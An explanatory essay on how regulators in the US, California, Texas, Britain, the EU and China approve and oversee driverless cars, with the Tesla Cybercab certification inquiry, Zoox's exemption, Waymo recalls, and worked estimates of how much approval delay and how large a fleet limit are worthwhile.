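A regulator could easily miss a safety problem before release, because there is no driverless record to inspect. It has to judge simulations and supervised driving, and a flawed simulator will mislead the regulator as well as the company. Prior approval helps most when the company has bad results it doesn't want to discuss, or when its managers want to launch and are interpreting mixed results too favorably. If the company and the regulator are both honestly mistaken about safety, only keeping the first stage of the rollout small helps.

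### What American vehicle standards cover

A new car in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lights and airbags. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets them, and NHTSA doesn't inspect it before it goes on sale. The law forbids a manufacturer to certify a car if reasonable care would have shown that the certificate was false or misleading, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026).

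The standards contain almost nothing about driving skill, because they were written for vehicles driven by a licensed person. The nearest thing to a driving test is a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in light vehicles, and NHTSA is revising the rule's tests and first compliance date. According to the Office of Management and Budget's entry for a planned federal rule, there is "no uniform approach" to assessing how safely automated vehicles drive.

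Waymo could therefore put its software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals without showing NHTSA that the software drove well. A company that removes the pedals faces much closer federal scrutiny, even if its software is better.

### The Cybercab

Before launching the Cybercab in September 2026, Tesla certified that the car met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), dated the day of the launch, opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 cars. The agency wanted to know how far the certification depended on Tesla's decision that some standards didn't apply to a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

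One standard requires a foot control for the brakes. Tesla might argue that this makes no sense in a car that nobody drives. But Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, saw no reasonable reading of the standards that would let the Cybercab comply, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*.

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information about the Cybercab, to be answered under oath. It asked whether Tesla had attached temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them, which might break a ban on disabling required safety equipment. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and then asked to keep its whole reply confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel can refuse that request or demand a public version. By early November the agency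 hadn't said that the Cybercab broke any standard, according to *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* (UA.News).

Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* gives the fines for not fully answering the regulator's questions. They are the same as the fines for failing to report a crash. The fine for a single violation would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum. Tesla could afford the fine, but a false answer under oath would be far riskier.

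Tesla expanded its Cybercab fleet rapidly while NHTSA investigated, and self-certification doesn't prevent that. The certification inquiry also wouldn't settle whether the Cybercab drives well. However well or badly it drives, the car would need an exemption or new controls if Tesla lost, and would still have a valid certificate if Tesla won.

### Zoox's exemption

Zoox had earlier taken the same route as Tesla and certified its own car, which had no manual controls. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2023. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox defended the certification but accepted that NHTSA read the rules differently. The agency granted a demonstration exemption in August 2025, more than two years after the inquiry began. Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the cars fully complied, and NHTSA barred it from charging fares.

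In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers, because it judged that the car was at least as safe overall as one that met all eight. The exemption runs until 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA (2026).

The conditions of Zoox's exemption give NHTSA unusual control over how the cars operate. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its cars run, and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. It can't sell the cars to the public. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a system of "operational authorizations", which are initially based on what the software can do now and can be widened later.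 The agency can also tighten the terms or withdraw the exemption.

That is a federal version of staged rollout, but it applies to Zoox because its cars are missing equipment. Waymo needed no such permission, even though its fleet was about 40 times as large as the 105 cars Zoox had in July.

The limit of 2,500 cars a year does little to keep the first stage small. At 200 miles a day each, 2,500 cars would cover the 14 million miles needed for a basic test of serious crashes in four weeks, while Zoox's 105 would take almost two years. The operational authorizations will matter more if NHTSA widens them only when the evidence supports it.

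### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA can still act against bad driving through its power over safety defects. An investigation usually starts with crash reports, complaints or a video. The agency asks the company for data and, if it finds a dangerous pattern, presses for a recall. Most companies recall their cars before NHTSA orders them to. If a company refuses, the agency can order a recall after giving it a chance to respond, and the company can challenge the order in court. For a robotaxi, the recall is normally a software update.

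Regulators can act on a defect before it injures anyone. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video showed one of its cars driving round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars by late November. It asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo refused, and the district had no power to make it stop. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December. Its cars kept passing stopped buses in Austin after the update.

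The incidents don't appear in Waymo's crash rate because these cars hit no children. NHTSA was still right to treat the incidents as a defect, because the rule protects children who step out without looking. But the recall didn't guarantee that the fix worked, and Waymo's later recalls for floods and construction zones didn't guarantee that their fixes worked either.

The second inquiry concerns driving skill, which is harder to judge. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

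NHTSA asked whether the car had been careful enough before the child appeared, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison doesn't answer that, because it gives the human driver the same starting speed. Over a fixed braking distance, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount:

17² − 6² = 253

A car that started braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child, since 15² is only 225. So the car may have reacted better than a person would and still have been going too fast, and a crash standard based on reaction times would not measure that.

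NHTSA generally can't take a company's cars off the road overnight while it investigates. California can, as Cruise's suspension and the freeway ban showed.

### Federal rules for driving behaviour

NHTSA wants to fill the gap in its standards. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said it would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, and that it aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that he wanted manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a car had passed the tests.

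By late 2026 this was still a plan. The federal agenda scheduled a first request for public comment for October, but Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a roundup from 19 November, doesn't mention one. In July, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to help develop the standards. If the consortium runs for the full three years, it will finish about six months after Morrison's deadline.

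The rules closer to completion mostly remove obstacles. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars designed never to have a human driver, and is revising the rules on mirrors, wipers and lights. *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that these changes adapt existing standards and create no new ones for automated driving. The old standards remain in force until the changes take effect, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

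If NHTSA publishes 100 test situations, manufacturers know what their cars must pass, but they can tune their software to those situations and learn little about how it handles others. The agency could vary speeds and positions within published ranges, but manufacturers would then find it harder to know in advance that their cars would pass. It is also much harder to write a fixed test for slowing down when children are nearby than for stopping for a school bus.

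NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a voluntary scheme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, including independent assessment of companies' safety processes. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2026. It has also asked for comments, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), on a draft international regulation that relies on safety cases and audits of how companies manage safety, as well as on tests.

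The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from February 2026, would require companies to have a safety case and raise the exemption limit from 2,500 cars a year to 90,000. A safety case would do much less if the company only kept it on file than if a regulator had to accept it before launch, and the higher limit makes that difference important. Another bill, by the California congressman Kevin Mullin, deals mainly with robotaxis that get in the way of emergency crews. San Francisco's mayor backed it in July (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). By that autumn, neither bill had changed the federal rules for robotaxis.

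### California and Texas

States license human drivers, so they have become the main authorities deciding whether driverless cars can use their roads. KANW's *Advocates urge New Mexico lawmakers to enact stricter regulations* (2026) lists six states that require a permit or state authorisation: Arizona, Arkansas, California, Hawaii, Nevada and Texas. In New Mexico, by contrast, a company can test driverless vehicles after giving five days' notice, without submitting any safety data.

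The California DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Companies also need permits from the Public Utilities Commission to offer paid rides. In spring 2026, the DMV revised its rules, which made heavy trucks eligible for permits and set a minimum test distance for each stage (50,000 miles for cars). Police previously had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but since July they have been able to send the company a notice.

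The 50,000-mile minimum is far too short to test safety by counting crashes. An unsupervised car that had injury crashes at ten times the human rate would still have a 15% chance of covering that distance without one. If a safety driver prevented nine in ten of those crashes, the chance would be 83%. The DMV therefore has to examine why safety drivers took over and what would have happened if they hadn't.

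Texas allowed driverless cars for years without a special permit. Since May 2026 companies have needed state authorisation, which the state grants largely on their own statements that the cars can obey traffic law, meet federal standards and stop safely after a failure. According to KEDT, companies must also make emergency plans with local police and take part in a public engagement portal. The state can now restrict or withdraw an authorisation if the cars endanger the public, but it requires much less evidence beforehand than California does.

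If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab didn't comply with federal standards, Tesla's statement to Texas that it does would be wrong, and the state would have grounds to act.

A state with strict rules can't stop a company from starting in another state. Kara Kockelman, the engineering professor, told KEDT that Waymo and Tesla began offering rides in Austin partly because Texas was permissive. Strict rules in California may therefore move some of the riskiest early miles to Texas, and Californians would later benefit from what the company learned while putting people on Texas streets at risk.

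### Britain, the European Union and China

| Place | Evidence needed before driverless service | Limit on numbers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law, conventional controls | Company certifies the equipment | None | In force |
| US federal exemption | NHTSA accepts that overall safety is at least equal | 2,500 cars a year | In force |
| California | Separate permits for each stage | No fixed number | In force |
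| Texas | State authorisation, largely on the company's statements | None | In force since May |
| Britain | Approval against a "careful and competent" driver | Not yet settled | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| European Union | Approval of the vehicle and its driving system | 1,500 cars per model a year | In force |
| China | Local permits, stage by stage | Varies by city | In force in pilot areas |

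The wording of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the most demanding standard. The government must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The invented car in the opening section would fail this standard because it had more injury crashes than careful drivers, although it had fewer than average drivers. But there is no reliable crash rate for careful drivers, so the approval authority will need another way to apply the standard. It could ask experts whether a car behaved as a careful driver would. They could at least have judged the speed of the car in Santa Monica this way.

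In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car. For driverless systems, the authority examines the company's safety management and test results, and can run its own tests. The EU's rules suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate in 2013. By the 3/r rule, a company would need 750 million miles without a death to show that it meets this target. The authority therefore has to rely on engineering arguments at the start, much as Waymo's Safety Board does, but unlike Waymo, it doesn't lose revenue by refusing approval.

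The EU also limits each model to 1,500 driverless cars a year. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that Tesla plans to build up to a million Cybercabs a year near Berlin from 2029. A company investing on that scale will press hard for a higher limit.

Chinese cities generally issue permits in steps, first for testing, then for carrying passengers, and then for charging them. In Beijing's pilot area, companies had to move the safety supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back, and finally out of the car. A supervisor in the back can't do much in an emergency, so that step tests the company's confidence more than it protects anyone. National guidelines from 2023 let cities approve fully driverless taxis with at least one remote staff member for every three cars. Remote staff at that ratio can rescue stuck cars quickly but can't prevent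 most sudden crashes.

A Chinese city can easily slow or stop a company because it controls each permit. But the public gets little crash data from the permit programmes, so outsiders can't check whether officials advance companies because their cars are safe or because the city wants a successful local industry.

### How much delay is worth it

The strongest reason for requiring approval is that the company knows more than anyone else about its car. Liability and reputation depend on what outsiders discover later, whereas a regulator can make the company disclose failed tests before approving the car. Requiring approval also works on a start-up that couldn't pay for the harm it causes, because the regulator can stop the launch by refusing a permit. And it protects careful companies from a rival whose crash would damage trust in all of them.

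Against this, every month spent reviewing a car that is safer than human drivers leaves people to be hurt in crashes it would have prevented. Let q be the chance that a new car is worse than human drivers, and g the share of such cars that the review catches. Let H be the extra serious crashes that a bad car would cause before somebody stopped it, and B the number that a good car would prevent each year. The longest delay worth accepting, in years, is then

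q·g·H / ((1 − q)·B)

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cause about 22 extra serious crashes in six months if its serious-crash rate were twice that of human drivers, and would prevent about 22 in a year if its rate were half that of human drivers. This example assumes that the review catches 70% of bad cars.

| Chance that the car is worse than people | How good a good car is | Longest worthwhile delay |
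|---|---|---|
| 20% | Half the human rate | 9 weeks |
| 20% | 95% below the human rate, like Waymo | 5 weeks |
| 50% | Half the human rate | 8 months |

The calculation assumes that a review delays the whole fleet and that a serious crash counts equally whoever causes it. A company that applies while it is still testing would lose less time. But the results don't support a review that takes years, or one that repeats the same long process for every update.

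They also suggest being stricter with a newcomer than with a company that has a long, good record, because q is higher for the newcomer. But an established company that wanted to keep rivals out would ask for the same thing. Preparing the evidence also has fixed costs, which are harder on small fleets. A $20 million safety case would cost $5,000 per car for a fleet of 4,000, but $200,000 per car for a fleet of 100. A regulator can reduce the unfairness by letting newcomers start with a few cars on modest evidence, and by applying the full test to every company that wants to expand, including those already operating.

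### Independent review, shared data and fleet limits

A small agency deciding whether to approve a car may lack the engineers to challenge the company's simulator, so it could require an outside review. If the company chooses and pays the reviewer, a reviewer who rejects too many cars will lose clients. The regulator could instead choose the reviewer and bill the company. That reviewer could also set the initial confidence in the car that the Bayesian methods described earlier need.

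A regulator can require companies to share data without delaying them. It could make each company publish its driverless miles by month and area, as IIHS has asked NHTSA to do, and file its predicted crash rate before removing the safety driver. If the cars then crashed at three times the predicted rate, the regulator would have grounds to halt expansion without first proving a defect. Mileage and crash descriptions reveal far less to competitors than source code and some test methods, which companies have a fair claim to keep secret.

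Fleet limits protect people even when reviewers wrongly approve a car. If a car might have serious crashes at twice the human rate, and a regulator wants an average of no more than one extra serious crash while it gathers six months of evidence, the regulator should allow about 130 cars, each driving 200 miles a day. A fleet at the EU's limit of 1,500 cars would reach that average in 16 days, and one at the American limit of 2,500 in less than ten. Neither limit came from such a calculation. The EU's is a general limit for models made in small numbers, and because it applies to each model, a company could double its fleet by putting the same software in a second model.
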